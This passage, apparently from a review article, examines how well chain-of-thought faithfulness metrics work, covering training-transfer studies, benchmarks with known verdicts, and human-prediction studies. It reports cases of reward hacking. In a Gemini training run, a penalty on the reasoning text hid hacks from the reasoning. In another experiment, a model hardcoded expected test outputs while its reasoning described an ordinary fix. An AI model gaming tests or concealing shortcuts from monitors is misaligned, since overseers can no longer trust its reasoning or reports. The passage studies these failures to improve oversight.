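This reasoning can fail in two ways. First, a model can learn to score higher on a test without gaining the property the test is meant to measure. The other scores would then stay the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they measure a different property. Second, training can change several properties at once. If it makes a model both more accurate and more dependent on its written steps, two scores might rise together even though each responds to a different change.

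### A penalty on the reasoning text

Google described a case of the first kind in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the company's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

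In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

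Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, so that for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the model hacked more often and disclosed fewer of its hacks.

The first score rose without the second because training acted directly on the first. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that the properties are distinct, unless the researcher also checks how the model raised the first score.

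### Training on one test at a time

Sun and colleagues built a framework called FaithMATE to study how training on one faithfulness test affects the others. They used three models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes 40 CoTs for each question.
2. One test scores them all.
3. The model trains on the results. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce the highest-scoring CoT. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer the highest-scoring CoT to the lowest-scoring one.
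4. The trained model writes new CoTs for test questions, and all the tests score them.

For the elephant question, one CoT might compare the animals' weights, and replacing a word with its opposite might lower the probability of answer B by 0.60. Another might name the elephant immediately and then add facts about trunks, and the same kind of edit might lower the probability by only 0.02. Training on the mistake test would treat the first CoT as preferred and the second as rejected.

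DPO minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred CoT, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred CoT gains probability relative to the rejected one.

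Sun and colleagues scored the results with six tests: the four text edits (early answering, mistakes, filler and paraphrasing), CC-SHAP, and the parametric unlearning test, which here measures the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They used CC-SHAP only for scoring because it takes about five minutes per question. They left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

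The transfer score for training on test $i$ and scoring with test $j$ is

$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c),$$

where $c$ is the original model's CoT and $c'$ the trained model's. A positive value means that training on one test improved the score on the other.

### How far the gains spread

This table counts how often the untrained-for score improved. With no real effect, about half the changes would be improvements.

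| Trained on | Scored with | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four text edits | Parametric test | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Parametric test | Text edits and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |
| One of the four text edits | The other three text edits | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Mistakes | Paraphrasing | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Paraphrasing | Mistakes | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Training on a contextual test improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases, which suggests that the two kinds of faithfulness have something in common. Five of the eight exceptions came from Gemma on LogiQA, where most of the contextual training worsened the parametric score.

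On LogiQA, training on the filler test raised the parametric score by an average of 0.026, which is 79% of the gain from training on the parametric test itself. But two of the six models gained 0.103 and 0.080, and the changes in the other four add up to slightly less than zero.

Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable training target because its gains spread more consistently, but the evidence is thin. They left Llama with SFT out of the LogiQA count for parametric training because its contextual scores were so poor. Including it would change that count from 23 of 25 to 24 of 30 and bring the total to 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer in the other direction.

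The CC-SHAP results are harder to reconcile with the correlations among tests. CC-SHAP barely correlates with the mistake test across questions, yet training on mistakes raised the CC-SHAP score in 10 of 12 cases. Training might have improved a shared property that had varied little from question to question, or it might have changed two separate properties at once.

Higher accuracy could be one such side effect. On OpenBookQA, all 30 trained models became more accurate, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. But on LogiQA, average accuracy hardly changed and gains still spread among the text-edit measures about as often as on OpenBookQA, so accuracy can't explain all of the transfer.

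Another possible cause is that training a model on its own CoTs may teach it to write tidier ones, whichever test was used to select them. Sun and colleagues compare each trained model with the original, so their transfer scores include any such effect. Training another model on randomly chosen CoTs would show how large the effect is.

### One model, four kinds of training

The scores of Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA after DPO show how uneven the transfer is. Higher is better in the first three columns. For paraphrasing, the best score is zero, and −0.022 means the original answer's probability fell by about two percentage points on average.

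| Trained on | Early answering | Mistakes | Filler | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on mistakes nearly doubled the mistake score, barely changed the early answering and filler scores, and moved the paraphrasing score further from zero. Training on paraphrasing improved three scores but did not change the mistake score.

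Training on a test was not always the best way to improve the score on it. Filler training raised the early-answering score more than early-answering training did, and early-answering training brought the paraphrasing score closest to zero. These tests may share a property that some training signals capture better than others, but then early-answering training should also have raised the filler score, and it did not.

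Chance could account for some of this. For mistake training, the 95% interval around the change in early answering runs from −0.042 to 0.036, so it includes a rise larger than the one from early-answering training. These intervals come from resampling the test questions and don't cover differences between training runs, so a second run with newly sampled CoTs might rank the four kinds of training differently.

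### Invariance or a readiness to change answers?

Across both question sets, mistake training made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. If the score were equally likely to get better or worse, at least 8 would get worse about one time in five, and Sun and colleagues singled out this pair because it was the most lopsided. The pattern is clearer without the three models whose mistake scores fell despite mistake training. The paraphrasing score got worse in seven of the remaining nine.

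Sun and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing rewards invariance, meaning the answer should stay the same after a harmless change, while the other three edits reward sensitivity. They propose that invariance supports sensitivity, but training for sensitivity can damage invariance. They also checked that their paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning, so faulty paraphrases probably don't explain the result.

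A simpler explanation is that training on mistakes just makes a model readier to change its answer after any edit. In that case, early answering and filler should also rise, since both reward changed answers. The two versions of Llama that trained on OpenBookQA mistakes give different results:

| Change in score | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | +0.088 | +0.095 |
| Early answering | +0.050 | −0.002 |
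| Filler | +0.067 | +0.008 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.058 | −0.016 |

The SFT model's results fit the prediction well. Every score that rewards a changed answer rose, and the paraphrasing score fell by two thirds as much as the mistake score rose. The DPO model's results don't fit, because it became much more sensitive to mistakes but showed little sign of a general change.

The loss on the paraphrasing test gives a rough estimate of the increase in general readiness, and subtracting it from the gain on the mistake test gives a rough estimate of the increase in sensitivity to meaning. For the five OpenBookQA models whose mistake scores rose, readiness accounts for 17% to 84% of each model's rise and 44% of their combined rise. On LogiQA, DPO raised the mistake score by 0.14 to 0.18, and readiness accounts for at most 27% of the rise in any model. These shares assume that, apart from the change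 of meaning, a paraphrase and a one-word mistake affect the answer equally.

The same idea can be tested on every kind of training. If readiness were the only thing that changed, changes in the mistake and paraphrasing scores would correlate at −1. Across the 30 trained models for each question set, the published changes correlate at −0.41 on OpenBookQA and −0.35 on LogiQA. Both correlations are negative, as expected, but they are far enough from −1 that much else must have changed too.

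The effect of paraphrase training is the hardest for the readiness explanation to account for. Under that explanation, the training should make a model change its answer less readily, which would lower its early-answering score. But on OpenBookQA, the score rose in all six models. This fits the claim that invariance supports sensitivity, though it would also fit a general improvement from training on selected CoTs.

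So a model's readiness to change its answers explains only part of the conflict between the two tests, though it explains most of it on some models. Sun and colleagues take the conflict as a sign that faithfulness has several facets, but under Yeo and colleagues' labels the same results would count as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness.

Sun and colleagues also merged pairs of trained Llama models by adding together the weight changes from their training. All six merged models scored higher than the original on mistakes, early answering and filler, but worse on paraphrasing. The most surprising result came from the pair trained on early answering and paraphrasing. Each model had improved on paraphrasing before merging (to −0.004 and −0.012), but the merged model scored −0.032. Merging seems to have increased both readiness and sensitivity. The sensitivity gain was far larger,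 since the merged model's early-answering score more than doubled, from 0.121 to 0.257.

### What changed in the text

To see what the training rewarded, Sun and colleagues read the OpenBookQA CoTs whose scores had risen most after Qwen2.5-7B was trained with DPO. They took the top 20 for each text edit, 27 different CoTs in total. Fifteen were in the top 20 for more than one edit, usually because the new reasoning supported the answer better than the old.

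Training can make a CoT support its answer better without improving the reasoning. One question asked which brake pads would stop a car quickest, and the options were wet, missing, worn or "off". In the original CoT, the model concluded that dry pads were best, which wasn't an option, and then picked the wet ones. After training, it claimed that wet pads increase friction "because water acts as a bonding agent", and picked them again. The answer was still wrong, but the early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

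The second CoT is more faithful if the false claim about friction led the model to choose wet pads, because the CoT has then become an accurate record of bad reasoning. But the model may have been going to choose wet pads anyway, in which case it has learned to write a justification that fits the answer. Early answering can't distinguish these cases, because even a justification of this kind could affect the answer once it is in the context.

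Eight of the 27 CoTs made large gains only on the mistake test. Their answers were right both before and after training, but their average length fell from 899 characters to 730, mostly because they lost repetition. Repetition can preserve a CoT's main point when one word is corrupted, so removing it makes the CoT easier to disrupt. The shorter CoTs may therefore score higher even if the model reaches its answers in the same way, although the model might also have come to depend more on each remaining sentence.

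The parametric test's top 20 CoTs included only one to three from each of the other lists, and some of the largest gains on that test came with little visible change in the text. Sun and colleagues infer that contextual and parametric faithfulness track different aspects of a CoT. The small overlap supports this inference, but lists of extreme cases are sensitive to noise. The comparison would be stronger if repeating the parametric test produced nearly the same list.

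### Changing what the model can use

*CASE*, by Wang and colleagues, combines training with a change to the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. Each part can be switched on separately, so it is possible to see which scores each one affects.

The training uses examples with ordinary CoTs and three kinds of altered example. In the first, the CoT argues for a different answer, and the model has to give that answer. In the second, a misleading cue in the question points to a wrong answer, and the model has to follow the CoT instead. In the third, the question is missing, and the model has only the CoT and the options. When the trained model answers new questions, the attention change blocks the answer from drawing directly on the question, so the model has to rely on the CoT.

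Two of the four tests are filler and early answering. A third swaps in a CoT for another answer, and a high rate of changed answers is good. The fourth keeps the CoT but swaps the question, and a low rate is good. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Version | Filler | Early answering | Swapped CoT | Swapped question (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
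| Original | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Training only | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Blocked attention only | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| Both | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 |

Training improved results on both swap tests, which closely resemble the training examples, but hardly changed results on the filler and early answering tests. The two pairs of tests plausibly measure different properties, because a model can follow its CoT whenever the CoT and the question conflict, and still not need the CoT to answer an easy question. On the elephant question, such a model would choose B from the question alone if dots replaced its reasoning, but would switch to C if it read a convincing CoT for C.

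Blocking attention improved scores on the filler, early answering and swapped-question tests. The swapped-CoT score barely moved, but it had little room to rise above 0.962. Part of the improvement follows from the design, because a model that sees dots in place of the CoT and can't attend to the question directly has little information to base its answer on. Random guesses among four options would change the answer 75% of the time. The higher filler score therefore confirms that the block works, but it doesn't establish that the CoT has become a better explanation.

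The block also doesn't force all the information into the words. As the model writes each word of the CoT, it can still attend to the question, and it can use the resulting internal states when it answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as influence through the CoT. But a person who reads only the text would miss any information about the question that is in those states and not in the words.

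On StrategyQA, with yes-or-no questions, the tests moved in opposite directions. For two of the three models, the full method improved filler, early answering and the swapped-CoT test but made the swapped-question score worse:

| Model | Filler | Early answering | Swapped CoT | Swapped question (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.708 | 0.324 | 0.612 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *CASE* | 0.930 | 0.679 | 0.834 | 0.480 |
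| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.926 | 0.273 | 0.628 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3 8B, *CASE* | 0.998 | 0.543 | 0.700 | 0.366 |

This might be a flaw in the test. For yes-or-no questions, Wang and colleagues let the model see the statement it has to judge, since it can't answer otherwise. Suppose the question changes from "Is an elephant heavier than a horse?" to "Is a horse heavier than an elephant?" A model that reads the animals' weights in its old CoT should switch from yes to no, but the test would count that switch as unfaithful.

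The filler scores are also odd, because a model that guessed between yes and no would keep its original answer about half the time, so guessing can't produce a change rate of 0.998. Perhaps the model often gave no usable answer after the dots. If so, the score would partly measure how well the model handles strange input, which is closer to robustness than to faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues combine the four tests into one score, which rose from 0.543 to 0.723 for Llama on StrategyQA. A developer who wanted the model to need its CoT would welcome that rise. But the share of answers that changed when the question was swapped also rose, from 38% to 48%, and a developer trying to stop the question from bypassing the CoT would have to find out why before welcoming the higher score.

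## Do the measures work when the right verdict is known?

On StrategyQA, scores improved on three of Wang and colleagues' tests and got worse on the fourth, and the scores alone can't show which tests are right. Even if all four had agreed, they could have shared a flaw. To find out whether a test works, researchers need to try it on CoTs whose faithfulness they can establish in some other way.

### Planting a belief

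Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit facts stored in a model to create cases where the right verdict is known. For example, they edit one copy of a model so that it falsely represents Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it falsely represents her as a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

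Applied to the first copy, a good metric should score the researcher explanation above the lawyer one. The share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order is its causal diagnosticity:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\left(\mathbf{1}[F(u)>F(v)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[F(u)=F(v)]\right),$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ the faithful explanation, $v$ the unfaithful one and $F$ the metric. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.50.

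Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks (fact checks, analogies, counting the objects in a category, and multi-step questions from StrategyQA) and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each metric therefore has eight scores. Simulatability here is the gain in a student model's prediction, not corrected for leakage.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
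| Early answering | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Mistakes | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Only the filler measure beat chance on every task with both models. CC-SHAP had both its highest and lowest scores on the analogies task, where it ordered 94% of the pairs correctly for Gemma and 32% for Qwen.

These figures use the fall in the answer's probability. Recording only whether the answer changed worked much worse, probably because the answer usually changes for both explanations or for neither, which produces a tie. On the fact checks with Qwen, filler's diagnosticity was 0.83 with probabilities and 0.50 without them. The rate of changed answers may still be informative about a model over many questions, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two explanations of one answer.

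### What the filler test detects

Zaman and Srivastava's original filler edit replaces every character of the explanation with three dots. When they instead replaced the whole explanation with a single set of three dots, filler's average diagnosticity rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

With the shorter filler, however, the text after the edit is exactly the same for both explanations in a pair. If both led to the same answer, the probability of that answer after the edit is also the same and cancels out of the comparison. The result then depends only on whether the faithful explanation made the model more confident in its answer than the unfaithful one did. The published scores fit this account. For Qwen on the fact checks, diagnosticity was 0.948 whether the filler was dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks.

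So the best metric in the study measures how well an explanation supports the answer. This is sensible for the main experiments, which plant a belief by putting the new fact in the prompt and asking the model to use it, so an explanation that calls Rihanna a lawyer contradicts the prompt. Outside the benchmark, however, an unfaithful CoT may support its answer very well. For example, a model that follows a professor's hint and then writes a convincing argument for the hinted option would probably get a high filler score.

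The paraphrasing results have a similar cause. If a faithful explanation supports the answer more strongly, any edit that damages it can do more harm. The mistake test counts that harm as evidence of faithfulness, while the paraphrasing test counts it as evidence of unfaithfulness. In an additional experiment with three sizes of Qwen2.5, the diagnosticities of the two tests correlate at −0.76 across the 12 combinations of model and task. On object counting, the 32-billion-parameter model's paraphrasing score was 0.12, so the test rated the wrong explanation as more faithful in nearly nine pairs out of ten.

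Reversing the paraphrasing score, as Resck and colleagues do, would make it an excellent test in that case. But on the fact checks with the 72-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing got 0.76 and mistakes got 0.32, so the reversed score would fail there.

### Beliefs that don't take hold

The known verdicts are reliable only if the edits worked. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities that the edited model assigned to each explanation. The faithful explanation was nearly always the more probable one on the fact checks, but less than half the time on the analogies.

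The analogies are meant to give the model beliefs that contradict very familiar facts. For example, a prompt might state that Osaka is the capital of Japan, so that the model has to relate Tokyo to Japan as a city and not as its capital. But the model may still treat Tokyo as the capital, in which case the explanation labelled unfaithful is the faithful one. The check isn't conclusive, since sentences about capitals might just be more common, but it makes it hard to count CC-SHAP's 0.94 on this task as a success.

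Models also don't usually hold their beliefs in a prompt, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, which writes new facts into the weights. The edits took hold more reliably than before on both object counting and the analogies, but filler's score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on object counting and rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on the analogies. Filler still ranked first overall. The choice of editing method made a significant difference only on the fact checks, where many of the MEMIT edits failed.

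The explanations in the main experiments are artificial too, because the researchers supplied them. When Qwen wrote its own, the filler metric scored between 0.49 and 0.53, and paraphrasing went from one of the worst metrics to the best, scoring between 0.51 and 0.67. Zaman and Srivastava found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation, and noted that on analogies and object counting, Qwen's explanations often didn't reflect the edits. But they don't report that problem for the fact checks, where filler fell from 0.83 to 0.49, which is a serious weakness in a metric meant to evaluate what models write.

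The design also leaves out hint and counterfactual tests, which safety researchers use most. These tests require the model to write a new explanation, so they can't score one that someone else supplies, as the design requires.

### Answers that reveal the computation

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, use tasks in which the output shows which intermediate computations must have taken place, so they don't need to edit the model.

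In an invented example, a prompt contains one table that pairs animals with random words and another that pairs those words with random four-digit numbers. The model has to give the elephant's number. Suppose the elephant's word is "river", whose number is 7391, and the model answers 7391. It could hardly have guessed that number, so it must have identified "river" to get it. If its CoT gives the elephant's word as "lamp", that step is unfaithful, even though the answer is right.

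Gur-Arieh and colleagues automatically label whole CoTs and individual steps. Their benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled CoTs from 10 models on 13 tasks. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful CoT gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Chance is 0.50, as with diagnosticity, but here the two CoTs don't have to answer the same question.

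Most metrics performed close to chance, were heavily biased towards one verdict, and got worse as CoTs got longer. The best metric for whole CoTs scored 0.70, and a different metric was best for single steps, scoring 0.59. Neither did well in the other setting, and both took a lot of compute to run.

Suppose that half the CoTs are unfaithful and that the scores of faithful and unfaithful CoTs follow normal curves with the same spread. With the best possible cutoff, a measure at 0.70 would then classify 64% of the CoTs correctly, and one at 0.59 would classify 56% correctly. Neither is accurate enough for a doctor or a safety team to rely on when deciding whether to trust a particular CoT.

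This design is the strongest because its labels come from what the model did and don't depend on a planted belief or on how the text reads. Its weakness is that it needs tasks with essentially one way to reach the answer, since only then can the answer reveal the computation. Most questions people ask offer many ways to reach an answer. A metric that fails on tables of random words might do better on those questions, but anyone who wants to use it on harder cases now needs a reason to expect it to work there.

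### What experts can see

For FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues had two human experts label each CoT separately, discuss the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and then check each other's work. They discarded any case they couldn't settle. The experts' final agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the question set.

That figure measures agreement after discussion, not how often two experts would reach the same verdict independently. Discarding the unsettled cases also removes those that automatic detectors would probably get wrong most often.

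A larger problem is that the experts judged only from signs in the text, most often a skipped step. But the model might have skipped that step in its actual reasoning too, in which case the CoT is an accurate record.

In one of their examples, the model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. In its CoT, it traces the word to the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concludes that it never stood for anything. The experts marked this as unfaithful, saying the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Arguably the model didn't overturn anything, since a word with a Greek root isn't an abbreviation. Either way, we can't tell from the text how the model chose its answer.

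Shen and colleagues tested 11 detectors against these labels and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged CoTs that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful CoTs that the detector flags. The scores are averages over the four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the only models on which they ran every detector.

| Detector | Kind | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole CoT | Language model | 72 |
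| Judge checks each step | Language model | 64 |
| Mistakes | Edit | 52 |
| Answer tracing | Token probabilities | 47 |
| Early answering | Edit | 45 |
| Random guessing | Baseline | 40 |
| Paraphrasing | Edit | 39 |
| Option shuffling | Edit | 38 |
| Information gain | Token probabilities | 38 |
| Removing steps | Edit | 37 |
| Perplexity | Baseline | 37 |

Random guessing is too generous a standard. About 33% of the CoTs in the benchmark are unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every one of them would have an F1 of

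$$\frac{2 \times 0.33}{1 + 0.33} = 0.50,$$

or 50 on the scale of the table. Apart from the judges, only the mistake test does better than that, and only just. Shen and colleagues found that it worked best on algebra, where each step depends on the last, and worse on factual questions, where an edit often hits a step that doesn't matter.

The judges' lead is less impressive than it looks because they and the experts had much the same instructions. The experts' guide listed rationalisation after the fact, gaps and contradictions as signs to look for, and the published judge prompt describes the same signs. Judges and experts alike would accept a smooth, complete justification that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they share a method, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

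Shen and colleagues also report that unfaithful CoTs from the more advanced models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are harder to detect, and suggest that they are more deceptive. The whole-CoT judge's average falls from 72 to 52 for these models, but much of that decline could have nothing to do with deception. The average for random guessing also falls, from 40 to 25, because F1 tends to be lower when unfaithful CoTs are rarer.

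### Two models in the right order

Another approach is to find two models that differ in faithfulness by some outside standard and check whether the metrics rank them correctly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen's CoTs acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%.

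Like Wang and colleagues' definition, their metrics are based on the idea that the prompt should influence the answer only through the CoT. A faithful CoT should be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (the prompt adds nothing) and necessary (the answer depends on it).

| Metric | What it measures | Order of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | How unsure an outside model is about the answer after reading the CoT | As predicted |
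| Grad-DE | Share of the answer's sensitivity that comes from the prompt | As predicted |
| Grad-Nec | Share of the answer's sensitivity that comes from the CoT | As predicted |
| KL-Nec | How far the answer probabilities shift when the answer can't draw on the CoT | Reversed |

For the two gradient metrics, let $g_t$ be how strongly a small change to token $t$ would affect the model's loss on its answer. Then

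$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{CoT}} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t},$$

and Grad-DE is the same fraction with the prompt's tokens on top. Jia and colleagues treat these as their main measures. They had a further reason to distrust metrics like KL-Nec, which compare probability distributions. A related measure of completeness, KL-DE, varied with how certain the model was of its answer and so didn't cleanly track its use of a shortcut.

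With two models, a metric that ranked at random would be right half the time. The differences were statistically significant, but the models could differ on each metric for reasons other than faithfulness. The two gradient metrics are shares of the same total, so they aren't independent evidence. They could also reflect the length of the CoT. If every token mattered equally, Grad-Nec would be about 0.80 for a 200-token prompt with an 800-token CoT and about 0.90 for the same prompt with an 1,800-token CoT, so a model would look more faithful simply by writing more.

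Jia and colleagues conclude from the reversal that KL-Nec is biased, but KL-Nec may have correctly measured a different property, necessity. Suppose a model writes, "The professor thinks it is C, and I trust that, so C." This CoT fully acknowledges the hint, but it is unnecessary because the hint is still in the prompt, and the model would probably choose C without writing anything. A model that often did this would score high on disclosure and low on necessity. Zaman and Srivastava argue that, conversely, a CoT can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, so acknowledgement is a questionable standard for judging KL-Nec.

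A training experiment by Jia and colleagues is a better check. They rewarded Gemma 3 4B for repairing programs to pass a set of visible tests. The model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs into the code. As in BonaFide, the output shows the shortcut, so a CoT that describes an ordinary bug fix is plainly misleading.

Ordinary training almost never produced CoTs that revealed the trick. Three of four modified training methods produced such CoTs much more often and also lowered Grad-DE. The fourth did neither. This supports Grad-DE, but the methods were designed to weaken the direct path from prompt to answer, so they might have lowered the score even if the CoTs had not revealed the trick more often.

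### Separate facets or failing metrics?

A metric that fails on known cases may still measure a different aspect of faithfulness. Diagnosticity tests whether a metric gives higher scores to explanations that match a planted belief, and a metric that measures whether the answer depends on the text could reasonably fail that test. But someone who defends a metric this way should be able to name a set of known cases on which it succeeds, and few of the metrics have one. Filler and early answering succeed mainly with explanations that researchers supplied, and most of the metrics tested on BonaFide were close to chance.

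Weak metrics are enough to explain much of the disagreement. Suppose faithfulness is a single property, half of all CoTs have it, and two metrics each detect it with an AUROC of 0.70, matching the best metric on BonaFide. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the two metrics' scores will correlate at only 0.12 across CoTs. With an AUROC of 0.59, the correlation falls to 0.03. The average correlation of 0.01 between CC-SHAP and the mistake test in Parcalabescu and Frank's data is therefore about what two poor measures of the same property would produce.

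This doesn't make faithfulness a single property, since even perfect tests of disclosure and of dependence on the text would disagree about some CoTs. But the known cases do undermine the use of low correlations to count facets. A convincing count would require running every metric on cases where the right verdict is known for each proposed facet, such as disclosure of a hint and dependence on the text. Two facets would be well supported if some metrics succeeded only on the first set of cases and others only on the second.

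### Robustness and usefulness on the same cases

Zaman and Srivastava also ran paraphrasing and simulatability as metrics of faithfulness, on the same pairs as the other tests. Under Yeo and colleagues' labels, these would be measures of robustness and usefulness, and their average scores of 0.48 and 0.50 would not count as failures, because the faithful explanation need not be the more robust or more useful one. The simulatability result is almost guaranteed, since both explanations in a pair support the same answer and a student model will usually make the same prediction from either one.

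The answer entropy used by Jia and colleagues is also close to a usefulness score, because it measures how well an outside model can identify the answer from the CoT. It ranked Qwen above DeepSeek, which matches how the two models compare on disclosing hints. But it does not correct for CoTs that give the answer away.

Jia and colleagues come closest to scoring robustness separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, using either ordinary training or a modified version in which only the CoT tokens directly shaped the update. They then tested both models on new problems with wrong hints. The models followed the hints about equally often, so neither was more robust. When the modified model followed a hint, its CoT reflected the hint in about 90% of cases, while the ordinary model's disclosure declined over training. In a separate experiment on arithmetic with hints,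 the same modification improved both disclosure and accuracy when the hint was wrong. Disclosure and resistance to hints can therefore improve together, but the mathematics experiment shows that disclosure can also improve without resistance.

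## Does reasoning that helps others also score as faithful or robust?

A CoT can help someone predict the behavior of the model that wrote it, help another model answer or learn, or help a reviewer notice a problem, but it may do only one of these. If a model follows a professor's hint on the elephant question but writes out the animals' correct weights, its CoT could teach a student model but would not alert a reviewer to the hint. A CoT that mentioned only the professor could alert the reviewer but would not teach the student model about the weights.

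It is therefore worth asking whether usefulness is one property before asking whether it differs from faithfulness.

### Predicting the answer to the same question

To check whether a language model can stand in for a person in leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), three of the researchers who developed the score took the model's place on 600 items. Hase and colleagues compared the results in two ways. On whether an explanation gave away the answer, the researchers and the language model had a rank correlation of 0.53. On whether the explanation improved the prediction, the correlation was only 0.29. These are the counts behind the second figure:

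| Effect on the language model's prediction | Person: made it worse | Person: no difference | Person: improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made it worse | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No difference | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Improved it | 5 | 104 | 50 |

The language model and the person agreed on 351 items (59%). Always guessing "no difference" would have matched the person on 438 items (73%). When an explanation helped the language model, it helped the person less than a third of the time, often because the person could already predict the answer from the question. LAS is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular explanation will help a human reader.

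Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from crowd workers. The ratings didn't follow LAS, but they were higher when the explanation revealed the answer.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Another way to deal with leaked answers is to ask the reader about a different question. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation's precision as the share of such expectations that match the model's actual answers.

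The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and asked people to predict the models' answers from their explanations. Precision was between 77% and 84%. When the models were made to argue for the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does respond to badly misleading explanations. But there was no baseline without explanations, and people might have predicted many of the answers anyway.

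Chen and colleagues then asked people how plausible the same explanations were. Across four explanations of each answer, plausibility and precision had an average correlation of 0.012, so people's approval of an explanation is almost no guide to whether it will help them predict the model. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlation, since two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Precision is noisy too, because it depends on at most ten changed questions per explanation, but even if its reliability were only 0.1, correcting for noise in both measures would raise the correlation only to $0.012/\sqrt{0.388 \times 0.1} = 0.06$.

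*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes the missing baseline. In this study, 28 people saw StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and predicted its answer to a changed version of each question, first without an explanation and then with one. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could easily be chance, even if every prediction is treated as independent. Average confidence still rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may come from seeing the question a second time.

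The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that applied to the changed question. In other cases, a participant abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

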